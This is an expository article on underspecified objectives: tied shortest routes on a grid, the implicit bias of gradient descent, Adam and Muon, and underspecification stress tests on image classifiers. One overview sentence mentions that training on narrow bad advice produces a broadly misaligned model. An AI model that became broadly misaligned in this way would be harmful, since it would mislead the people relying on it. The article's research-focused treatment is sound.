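# Underspecified objectives and how a search chooses among equally good solutions

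## What an objective leaves open

An objective is the stated test or score by which someone judges solutions to a problem. It may be a request in plain words, a formula such as the length of a route, or a training loss, which measures how far a machine-learning model's outputs fall from the examples it learns from. The specifier is the person or body that sets the objective. A search is any process that looks for a solution, such as a route planner, a training run, or an AI agent working through a task. Most objectives have many solutions that meet them equally well, or nearly so. These make up the solution set, and the search still has to return one of them.

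An objective is underspecified when members of its solution set differ in some way that the objective does not measure. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar definition, calling the solution to a problem underspecified if many distinct solutions solve the problem equivalently. For example, x = 5, y = 5 and x = −90, y = 100 both satisfy the equation x + y = 10.

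The leftover choice is which member of the solution set to pick, and a search's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some members over others. The term comes from machine learning and doesn't imply prejudice or error. The bias can come from the search's starting point or from a preference its designers built in. It can also come from a tie-breaking rule, which selects one of several solutions with the same score and is often an accident of how somebody wrote the code. Or it can come from a default, which the search uses when the request doesn't cover a point. The specifier may not know that any of these exist.

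### Ties, near-ties and value

Solutions often have the same score when scores are small whole numbers. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, examine a method for tracing how a research field developed, in which a program looks for the highest-scoring chain of citations through the field's papers. If the score is just the number of links in the chain, many chains will probably tie for first place. If the score is a very large integer or a decimal, exact ties mostly disappear, but many chains score almost as high as the best one. Price and Evans doubt that the top chain should be singled out, because no single measure of a paper's importance is good enough to justify it. Rounding errors can also change which path comes first in some simple networks, and in a test on a three-dimensional lattice, floating-point calculation reported up to 58 points as lying on a best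 path where exact arithmetic finds 54.

When solutions are nearly tied, someone has to decide how close counts as a tie. Machine-learning researchers call a set of nearly tied models a Rashomon set, a name that the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines it as all the models whose loss on the data lies within a small tolerance ε of the lowest achievable loss. One way to set ε is to treat models as tied if a statistical test on the available data cannot tell them apart. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) does this with sets of 50 models, calculating how far a model's accuracy must fall below the best model's before a significance test rejects equal error rates. Measured accuracy within a set varied by as much as 16%,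 with the largest variation for a network reading breast ultrasound images. But models that did well on one held-out sample often did poorly on the other, so a good part of what decides the top scorer in such a set is luck.

A tie of either kind concerns only the solutions' scores, and the tied solutions may still differ in value. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains that the literature on such models uses "equally good" to mean similar performance on one chosen metric and one fixed dataset, and that models which are equally good in this sense can still differ in their predictions for individual people. Suppose two loan-scoring models are each right about 90% of applicants. They may be wrong about different applicants, so the first may turn down someone the second would approve. The lender's formula rates the models equally, but that applicant has good reason to prefer the second.

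### Three kinds of silence

A choice can remain open because a formula, the training data, or a request in words doesn't specify some point.

If a driver asks a phone for the fastest way home and two routes take about the same time, something other than arrival time, such as fuel use, has to decide between them. According to Google, its Maps app recommends the most fuel-efficient route when that route has roughly the same arrival time as the fastest, provided that a setting for this is on. A 2021 news report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists described the greener route as the default unless users opt out. It also quoted a company manager as saying that for around half of routes, Google could find a greener option with little or no added travel time. Near-ties are therefore common, and Google decides them for every driver who never changes the setting. The app also assumes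 a petrol engine if the driver has not entered an engine type.

Number puzzles show that training data may not determine the output for a new input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses one in which a rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the solver has to say what it does to 0. Nearly everyone will answer 0, although the three examples don't require it.

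The philosopher John Searle used a restaurant order to show how much a verbal request leaves unstated, an example Recanati (2002) discusses at length in *The limits of expressibility*. A customer orders a steak with fried potatoes. The customer assumes, without saying so, that the waiter will bring it to the table and not to the customer's house, and that the steak will not arrive encased in concrete. Waiters get it right because they share these assumptions. Searle thought there was an indefinite number of them, and that any words added to spell one out would rest on further assumptions. In earlier work, he had also held that a speaker can in principle say whatever the speaker can mean. Recanati argues that this principle, on its natural reading, conflicts with the restaurant example. If that is right, a longer request can shrink its solution set, sometimes a great deal, but cannot specify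 everything.

### Seventy ways across town

A street grid makes it easy to count the equally good solutions an objective leaves open. In a town four blocks wide and four blocks deep, every shortest route from the top left corner to the bottom right is eight blocks long, with four moves right (R) and four moves down (D). Each route is an ordering of those eight letters, so 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 routes tie exactly when the objective is length. *Path Counting for Grid-Based Navigation* (Goldstein, Walmsley and colleagues, 2022) gets the same 70 from Pascal's triangle, by writing 1 at the start and then giving each junction the sum of the numbers at the junctions leading into it.

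Suppose a program searches outward from the start, tries "right" before "down" at every junction, and keeps the first route that reaches each place. It always returns RRRRDDDD, which runs along the top edge and then down the side. Red Blob Games' programming tutorial *Implementation of A** shows the effect on a smaller grid. With east listed before south, the search goes east, east, south, south, and reversing the list produces the mirror image. Any fixed order produces long straight stretches. The tutorial also reports that the same search can return different, equally short routes in Python and C++, because the two languages' built-in queues may order equal entries differently. The route can therefore depend on a choice of language that was presumably made for other reasons. Goldstein and colleagues list other conventions that settle ties in ordinary route planners, including clockwise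 ordering of moves and sorting junctions by their coordinates.

If the walker tosses a fair coin at each junction where both directions are open, the shortest routes are not all equally likely. The edge route RRRRDDDD needs four tosses to come up "right", after which the walker is at the side of town and can only go down, so its probability is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. The strict zigzag RDRDRDRD doesn't reach a far edge until its seventh move, so it needs seven particular tosses and has a probability of 1 in 128. The edge route is therefore eight times as likely as the zigzag. The two routes that hug the edges together account for an eighth of all walks. The 40 routes that reach a far edge only at the seventh move make up more than half of the shortest routes but get less than a third of the walks. Price and Evans make the same observation about citation networks, where choosing evenly at each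 step does not sample the paths evenly.

Giving every whole route the same 1 in 70 chance takes more work. *Shortest-path percolation on random networks* (2024) describes a method that counts the shortest routes from the start to every junction, then walks backwards from the destination, choosing each previous junction with probability proportional to its count. For example, when the program is on the right-hand edge, one block from the destination, it must choose between a previous junction with 20 routes into it and one with 15. It should choose the first with probability 20/35, rather than the 1/2 that a coin flip would give.

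Goldstein and colleagues prefer another rule, because they want routes that stay near the straight line. At each step their program moves to the junction that the largest number of shortest routes pass through. On the four-by-four grid this cuts the 70 routes to 16, which still tie, so choosing one requires a further rule.

| Rule for choosing | Edge route RRRRDDDD | Zigzag RDRDRDRD |
|---|---|---|
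| Try right first | always | never |
| Coin at each open junction | 1 in 16 | 1 in 128 |
| Even draw over the 70 routes | 1 in 70 | 1 in 70 |
| Busiest junction next, coin for remaining ties | never | 1 in 16 |

Drawing evenly over the routes is one fair lottery, but there are others. Someone could draw evenly over the number of turns, from one to seven, and then evenly over the routes with that many turns. Since only two routes have seven turns, this returns the strict zigzag 1 time in 14 instead of 1 time in 70. An instruction to choose "at random" is incomplete until someone specifies what the draw is even over, so a random draw is a rule like the others, and no search through these 70 routes is neutral.

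### Why a learner cannot do without a bias

A program cannot learn from examples without a bias, as the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. In the definition that Gordon and desJardins quote from him, a bias is anything, apart from agreement with the examples themselves, that leads a learner to prefer one generalization to another.

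Suppose a program must learn which objects belong to a category. It starts with every possible way of dividing objects into members and non-members, and discards each division that conflicts with an example. For any object it has not seen, each remaining division that includes the object can be paired with one that excludes it but agrees about everything else. Exactly half of the remaining divisions therefore include the object, however many examples the program has seen. So a learner that relies only on consistency with its examples can classify the objects in those examples but no others.

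Ebtekar and colleagues run the same count for any number of possible answers. With n inputs, k possible outputs and m examples, k^(n−m) functions fit the examples, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give any particular output at an unseen input. In their number puzzle, the inputs and outputs both run from 0 to 18, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the three examples, about 288 quintillion, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. Drawing evenly from these functions, as on the street grid, would give every answer a 1 in 19 chance, the same as a learner would have without any examples. One function that fits is f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), counted in remainders after division by 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the function matches the examples, and at 0 it gives 9.

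The function f(x) = x may be simpler, but simplicity measured by description length depends on the language of the description. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. A preference for low-degree formulas, for example, does badly on a rule as plain as "round down to the nearest ten". Experience can't supply the bias from scratch either, because past problems are themselves a set of examples, and the same counting argument applies to generalizing from them to the next problem.

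This result is strong but narrow. The counting treats all functions as equally likely, which they presumably are not in the world, and that is why learners with suitable biases do so well. Mitchell's argument shows only that the bias has to come from somewhere other than the examples. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a bias towards short programs that can draw on whatever information the learner already has. This bias descends from a theory of induction whose claim to be the standard is still disputed. They also note that even a tie-breaking rule counts as a bias, so it is more useful to ask which bias a search has, and who set it, than whether it has one.

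The six cases below cover all three ways an objective can leave a choice open, and in each one researchers have proved or measured which solution the search returns. In the first three, from machine learning, the training data leave the choice open. They concern how training algorithms settle on one of many models that fit, why identically trained classifiers behave differently in use, and why training on narrow bad advice produces a broadly misaligned model. The fourth is a kidney exchange, which matches patients with other patients' willing donors. Its formula can score several sets of matches equally. The last two concern coding models that complete an ambiguous request, and coding agents that supply tools and safeguards the request didn't mention.

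## How training algorithms choose among models that fit the data equally well

During training, a rule called the optimizer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that turn its inputs into outputs, until the training loss is low. Networks usually have far more weights than the data can determine, so a great many settings of the weights fit equally well. For a small enough model, one can work out by hand which of these settings the optimizer returns, and why.

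### One equation with two unknowns

One simple model has two weights, x and y, and outputs x times its first input plus y times its second. Its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and a target of 5, so the model fits perfectly whenever (x, y) lies on the straight line x + 2y = 5.

Suppose the loss is half the squared error, ½(x + 2y − 5)². Its gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with each weight, is the error x + 2y − 5 times the inputs (1, 2). Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way against the gradient. At (0, 0), the error is −5 and the gradient is (−5, −10). With a learning rate (the factor that scales each step) of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1), where the error is −2.5. The second step moves them to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, 2).

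All these steps point along (1, 2), because the gradient is always a multiple of the example's inputs. With more examples, each contributes a multiple of its own inputs, so the weights can move only within the span of the training inputs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, uses this fact to prove which solution gradient descent reaches from zero. Every other solution differs from (1, 2) by a multiple of (2, −1), the direction at right angles to the data. Adding that multiple to (1, 2) leaves the fit unchanged but, by Pythagoras, lengthens the weight vector, so (1, 2) is the solution with the smallest Euclidean length, √5.

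At (3, 0) the error is −2, and the weights move along the same direction until they reach the line at (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to the starting point. This solution equals (1, 2) plus 1.2 × (2, −1). The second term was already present in (3, 0), and training doesn't change it because the data don't constrain it.

Other update rules reach different solutions. A program that changes only the weight with the larger gradient will always change y, whose gradient is twice that of x, and it reaches (0, 2.5). A program that changes both weights by equal amounts, taking smaller steps as it nears the line, reaches (5/3, 5/3). For this equation, each of these solutions is also the smallest by some norm, or measure of size.

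| Rule | Solution | What it makes smallest | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | ordinary length (Euclidean norm) | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | ordinary distance from the start | 3.4 |
| Larger gradient only, from (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | sum of absolute weights | 0 |
| Equal steps, from (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | largest absolute weight (max-norm) | 5/3 |

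All four solutions have zero loss, but they give different predictions for the new input (1, 0). That input is 0.2 × (1, 2) plus 0.4 × (2, −1). The first part contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the prediction of any model that fits the training example. The training example doesn't constrain the contribution of the second part. Gradient descent from zero adds 0 for the second part and predicts 1, while the other rules add 2.4, −1 and 2/3.

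A specifier who wanted (1, 2) could have asked for it by adding a penalty on squared length to the loss and letting that penalty shrink towards zero. Zhao shows that this gives the same solution as gradient descent started from zero. In this simple case, the inductive bias works like an extra, unstated term in the objective.

### From a line to a boundary

A simple classifier assigns inputs to classes by the sign of a weighted sum. The training data are called separable if a straight boundary can divide the classes perfectly, and usually many boundaries can. Standard losses fall as correct predictions become more confident, so once the classes are separated, doubling every weight lowers the loss without changing any decision. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and only their direction affects the decisions.

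Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the classifier's weights tends to the one that gives the widest margin, where the boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens because the loss makes an example's influence on the gradient shrink exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about it, so late in training only the examples closest to the boundary still have much effect.

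Convergence is extremely slow. The length of the weight vector grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the length requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this can help explain why it is useful to keep training after the training error has reached zero. The starting point also matters less than it did in the equation. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the result holds wherever training begins, provided the steps are small enough. Part of the starting point remains in the weights here too, but it becomes a negligible share of them as they keep growing.

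Later work extended a version of the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR, two standard sets of small images, and saw margins keep growing after the networks fit the data perfectly.

### Adam, Muon and a very small constant

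Engineers have usually trained large networks with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient, so a weight with a gradient of 2 moves about as far as one with a gradient of 1, much as in the equal-steps rule.

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on two examples, (1, 2) labelled "yes" and (−1, −2) labelled "no". Starting from zero, gradient descent gives weights in the direction (1, 2), while a method that changes both weights by equal amounts gives the direction (1, 1). Both classify the training examples correctly, but they disagree on the new input (4, −3). The first gives a score of 4 − 6 = −2, which means "no", and the second gives 4 − 3 = 1, which means "yes".

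*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam tends to the boundary with the widest max-norm margin, which measures the weights by their largest entry. Wang and colleagues had earlier proved that Adam tends to the boundary with the widest ordinary margin, as gradient descent does. The results differ because the earlier theorem includes ε, a constant that Adam's formula adds to the divisor to keep it away from zero, while the 2024 theorem leaves it out. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, sets ε to 0.00000001 by default.

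Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that both theorems describe the same training run at different times. While the gradients are large compared with ε, Adam takes nearly equal steps and approaches the max-norm boundary. Once the gradients are well below ε, the divisor in Adam's update is nearly constant, and Adam behaves like gradient descent. By then the weight vector is long, so changing its direction takes much more movement.

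If the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the step count, the change in behaviour comes after on the order of log(1/ε) squared steps. Reaching an ordinary margin wider than any max-norm boundary offers takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. With PyTorch's default ε, log(1/ε) squared is about 340 and 1/ε is a hundred million. Neither figure predicts a real step count, because the constants are unknown, but the gap is enormous. If the learning rate instead falls in inverse proportion to the step count itself, the time needed to reach the wider margin is exponential in a power of 1/ε. In that case, the theorem about where Adam ends up may describe a classifier that nobody will train long enough to reach.

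Muon, a newer optimizer, has spread quickly because it trains faster. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update across the matrix's main directions, whereas Adam evens it out across individual weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that Muon, with a decaying learning rate, is biased towards a wide margin by another measure, the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input.

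That result assumes exact evening-out, but in practice programs approximate it with a fixed number of rounds of a quick calculation and add a small stabilizing constant. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) proves that on linear classification problems this approximation instead favours the Frobenius margin, which uses the ordinary length of all the weights together. Removing the constant does not always restore the spectral margin, because too few rounds can leave a boundary that is widest by neither measure. Letting the number of rounds grow slowly during training does restore it. Programmers fixed the number of rounds and added the constant for numerical safety, but in the long run both affect which of the equally good solutions training chooses.

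The number of examples used in each training step, called the batch size, can also change which solution the algorithm reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, trained on one example at a time, converges to the boundary with the widest ordinary margin instead of the widest max-norm margin. Signum, a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, reaches the max-norm boundary whatever the batch size.

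In simplified networks, gradient descent learns simple structure first and adds complexity in stages, because it slows down in flat regions of the loss. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that a simplified version of the Muon optimizer is faster because it avoids those regions, and that it therefore loses the bias toward simple solutions. In their experiments, it had trouble finding structure shared by several tasks, and it may be more likely to fit features that only happen to correlate with the answer.

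### Equal error, different functions

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in a practical task, forecasting how much S&P 500 stock prices will fluctuate the next day. They paired four network designs with three optimizers: Adam, Muon and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. They tuned all twelve pairings separately, trained each 13 times, and tested on 564,795 held-out observations.

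The average errors lay between 0.574 and 0.591 on a normalized scale, and 59 of the 66 pairs did not differ significantly. Failing to find a difference does not prove equality, so Cortesi and colleagues also tested for equivalence. They found 45 pairs equivalent within a tolerance of 0.01 and 31 within 0.005.

To rule out chance differences in the starting weights, they then retrained every design from three shared starting points, with the data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, switching the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimizer did. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The models' predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

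The models also relied on different parts of the past. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, relied heavily on a band of days that were neither the most recent nor the oldest when trained with Muon, and more on the most recent days when trained with Adam. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to build portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% among portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns before trading costs. This difference would presumably matter to an investor, who has to pay those costs, but squared error does not measure it.

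A simple linear formula with hand-picked weekly, monthly and quarterly averages beat all twelve pairings, at 0.567. The data apparently contain little for a network to find, so ties are easy to produce. But Cortesi and colleagues note that in vision and language, the choice of optimizer often changes test performance itself.

Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which also uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to choose its steps. They trained four kinds of small network on images of handwritten digits, from 75 random starts per method, and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. When they stopped each run at its best test loss, the two methods did about equally well, but the quasi-Newton solutions were further apart, with higher loss barriers between them. With longer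 training, the quasi-Newton method reached much lower training loss than SGD and then did worse on new images.

This evidence is weaker than the stock study's. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not its outputs, so networks with distant weights can compute the same function. The comparison also varied both the algorithm and the batch size, because the quasi-Newton method used all the data at every step while SGD used batches of 64 images.

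A third experiment isolates Adam's division by past gradient sizes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, compared runs when their training losses matched. The effect of the learning rate mostly disappeared, which suggests that the learning rate mainly controls how far training has progressed. The effect of stronger or weaker division remained. On an image task, stronger division lowered the loss on most examples but could raise it on the hardest ones, and it changed which examples were hard. Two settings could therefore have similar average losses but do badly on different inputs.

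In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) propose exploiting these differences. Researchers mostly judge optimizers by speed, but Pascanu and colleagues want them to design and choose optimizers for the kinds of solutions those optimizers tend to find. Their main example is forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. They trained a small network on three scrambled versions of the digit images, one after another. Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact, retained more of the earlier versions than SGD or a variant of Adam. It also stored what it had learned in fewer dimensions, even when the optimizers started from the same weights. In a similar test that introduced the digits two at a time, lowering Adam's learning rate did not close the gap.

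Pascanu and colleagues call their examples, which use tiny networks, closer to thought experiments than to tested methods. The proposal is most attractive for fine-tuning, where a company adapts a large trained model, because the company can still change the optimizer at that stage but can no longer change the model's design.

### How much comes from the network itself

Writing the two-weight model differently can also change the answer, even with the same data, loss and optimizer. Zhao writes each weight as the square of another number and runs gradient descent on those numbers. A weight close to zero then barely moves, and the weight with the larger gradient gets further and further ahead. With very small steps, weights that start at 1 end near (1.35, 1.82), weights that start at 0.01 end near (0.16, 2.42), and weights that start at 0.0001 end near (0.02, 2.49). As the starting weights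 get smaller, the result approaches (0, 2.5), the solution from the larger-gradient rule.

Some researchers think that a neural network's architecture accounts for most of the bias toward some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) estimated how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD) arrives at each function that fits the data. They compared this with the function's probability among randomly drawn networks that fit the data. The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated. Most of the probability lay on a tiny share of functions, mainly simple ones, and they concluded that SGD is not the primary source of the bias.

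In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training networks without gradients. One of their methods, guess and check, draws random weights until a network fits every training example. They reported that the resulting networks did about as well on new data as those trained with SGD.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method, each of which fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 perfectly. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD scored 83.6% on new images and guessing scored 82.8%. But those weights were unusually large. Once a network with large weights fits the data, its loss is already tiny, so its gradients vanish and SGD stops while the decision boundary is still close to the examples. With standard starting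 weights, SGD scored 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because rescaling a layer of such a network does not change its decisions.

How much the architecture and SGD each contribute depends on the baseline. Chance on this task is 50%, so the architecture adds about 33 percentage points of accuracy and SGD about 13 more. SGD's contribution looks larger when counted in errors, because it cut the error rate from 17.2% with guessing to 3.7%, a reduction of nearly four-fifths. Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks improved SGD's results but did little for guessing, while deeper networks hurt both about equally. They attribute the gain from width to SGD and the loss from depth to the architecture.

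These experiments have to be small because a random function fits 16 yes-or-no labels with probability 1 in 65,536, and each further example halves that probability. Theory can handle larger cases, but only with simpler models. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied products of matrices, a common stand-in for networks. They proved that as the matrices get wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than ignoring the training data. Gradient descent does well in cases of this kind, so the search clearly matters here. They also proved that, with suitable scaling and no nonlinear step between the matrices, adding depth makes guess and check better, and eventually perfect. This conflicts with Peleg and Hein's finding on depth, which they hedged.

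*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) is the newest support for the architecture view. Madhow and Wang study networks of ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and set negative ones to zero. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and someone draws a larger network of width W and depth D uniformly from all those that fit. They prove that, with high probability, the larger network's error rate is at most on the order of w·d·W·D/n for n examples, ignoring logarithms. The larger network has about W²·D weights, so if the small one is small enough, the larger one will generalize from far fewer examples than it has weights.

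The proof works because the small network fits inside the larger one in a vast number of ways. Among the weights that fit the data, these good copies take up so much space that a random draw will probably land near one. The result does not contradict the theorem on width, which requires a symmetry that ReLU units lack. It also does not show that SGD samples the fitting weights uniformly, or that SGD could not do better than a random draw.

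Designers determine an architecture's bias, often without meaning to. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) examined untrained networks with random weights and found that they were already strongly biased toward some functions over others. But the familiar bias toward simple functions depended on components such as ReLU units, and other components could produce a bias toward almost any level of complexity.

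The size of a network's starting weights can also affect which solution an optimizer finds. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network from starting weights of 25 sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, all the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely helped. With Adam or Muon, accuracy varied by only about 4 percentage points.

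This resembles the leftover piece of (3, 0) in the equation, and one of the remedies is similar. Weight decay, a steady pull towards zero, would shrink that piece towards zero because nothing in the data restores it. A well-tuned SGD recipe that combined weight decay with a higher learning rate, momentum and altered copies of the images reached 94.2%, and the size of the starting weights no longer mattered.

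The evidence supports a limited version of each view. Architecture probably explains much of why networks that fit their data generalize at all. The stock forecasts show that, with the architecture fixed, the optimizer can still determine which of several equally accurate functions the network learns. In general, though, the effects of architecture and optimizer may not be cleanly separable, because gradient descent minimizes ordinary length only in the chosen coordinates. Writing the weights as squares, for example, changes which solution it finds.

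### Where the theorems stop applying

The exact results cover linear models and a few close relatives. Zhao points out that many of them identify which perfect fit training reaches, but assume that it reaches one. The guarantee is weaker for homogeneous networks trained with Adam or Muon than for linear models. Training is only shown to tend towards points that meet the basic mathematical conditions for a widest margin, and these points may not have the widest margin overall. Many of the proofs also assume very small or steadily shrinking steps and the full dataset at every step, while real training uses large steps and random batches.

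Extending the pattern by analogy is also risky. For products of matrices, researchers conjectured that gradient descent minimizes the nuclear norm, the counterpart of the sum of absolute weights. Zhao reports that the conjecture is false in general, and that gradient descent sometimes finds a solution of even lower rank than the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which makes it simpler in another sense.

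The theorems apply even less to large language models. The same words can be followed by different text in different documents, so no model can reduce the loss on a large body of text to zero. Training may therefore never reach the late phase in which the examples nearest the decision boundary dominate and a margin emerges. No theorem yet identifies which of the nearly tied solutions such training will produce.

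## Identically trained classifiers that behave differently in use

Engineers usually judge a finished classifier on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. They tend to treat two models that score equally well on this test as interchangeable. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, showed that such models can differ in important ways. They retrained models many times while changing only small details, usually the random seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and often the order of the training examples. The copies did almost equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on data that resembled real use. Their paper gave the problem its current name in machine learning, underspecification, and a simple test for it.

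### Two epidemics with the same early case counts

The paper's simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, an infected person recovers after D days on average and, early in the epidemic, when nearly everyone is susceptible, infects b others a day. Infections therefore grow at first at a rate of b − 1/D a day, which is new infections minus recoveries per infected person. Early case counts determine this difference, but not b or D individually.

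Suppose infections in a city of a million people start at 10 and grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. The pair b = 0.3, D = 10 fits, because 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2, and so does b = 0.7, D = 2, because 0.7 − 1/2 = 0.2. Both predict about 550 infections on day 20.

The forecasts diverge once the number of susceptible people falls substantially. Let R = bD, the average number of people an infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. Infections peak when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/R, because each infected person then infects only one other. In the model, the share infected at that moment is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. With b = 0.3 and D = 10, R is 3 and infections peak at 30% of the population, or 300,000 people at once. With b = 0.7 and D = 2, R is 1.4 and the peak is 4.5%, or 45,000 people.

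The forecast a program returns depends on where its search starts. At D = 10, a small change in D affects the growth rate only a hundredth as much as the same change in b, so gradient descent adjusts b and leaves D almost where it was. A search that starts at b = 0.5 and D = 10 ends almost exactly at b = 0.3 and D = 10. One that starts at b = 0.5 and D = 2 ends at about b = 0.69 and D = 2.05, which gives a peak of 4.7%.

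D'Amour and colleagues got a wide range of forecasts by varying only the starting value of D, and the spread depended on the distribution they drew it from. To narrow the range, epidemiologists use other evidence, such as patient studies to find how long people stay infectious and data on social contacts to help estimate b.

### When a better model has the same score

A model can also fail in use because of what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural conflict. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have judged the lesions using information that isn't in the photographs, so a model had to use their marks to get the best possible score. But in practice the classifier would be used on lesions that nobody had marked yet. In a conflict like this, the best-scoring model must be wrong in use. Every well-trained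 copy should have the same fault, and correcting it will lower the test score.

When an objective is underspecified, a model that would work well in use gets the same test score as models that wouldn't, so the test gives no reason to choose it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds appear in nature. A classifier can label these photographs correctly from the objects' shapes or from the backgrounds, but only shape will work for a bird in a street. The photographs don't show which cue the specifier wants, and shape isn't always the right one, since colour may be more useful for traffic signs.

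This distinction affects what engineers can do about a failure. In a structural conflict, they have to give up some test accuracy or collect different data. If the problem is underspecification, they may be able to require the behaviour they want without losing accuracy. Retraining helps to tell the two apart, because every copy should have the same defects if the conflict is structural, whereas the defects may vary if the problem is underspecification.

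### The retraining test

D'Amour and colleagues run the same training pipeline (data, network design, optimizer and settings) repeatedly with different random seeds and check that the models do about equally well on held-out data. They then apply stress tests, which examine behaviour that the held-out test doesn't measure. Some compare accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from changed conditions, such as a new camera, or alter one detail of an input that shouldn't affect the answer.

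If the copies' stress-test results vary much more than their ordinary scores, the training data probably don't determine the behaviour that the stress test measures. The researchers also check whether the ordinary score predicts which copies will do well on the stress test, because if it does, the copies were not equally good. Finally, they look for signs that the differences are systematic, because accuracy on a small group of examples varies by chance.

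Agreement between copies is harder to interpret than disagreement. Copies that differ only in their seed share an architecture and an optimizer, and either can push every copy towards the same solution even when other solutions fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues therefore say that their method underestimates the problem.

### What the stress tests found

The image results show the pattern most clearly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. They tested both sets on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage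 points.

| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The standard deviation on pixelated images was 2.4 points, so the best and worst of the 50 copies probably differ by around 10 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, partly because the scores on ordinary images barely differed.

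The variation was much smaller on some tests, and it accounts for only part of the failure. All the ResNet-50 copies lost more than half their accuracy on pixelated images, and the seed affected only the size of the loss. The common loss could come from a bias that all the copies share or from a lack of information in the corrupted images.

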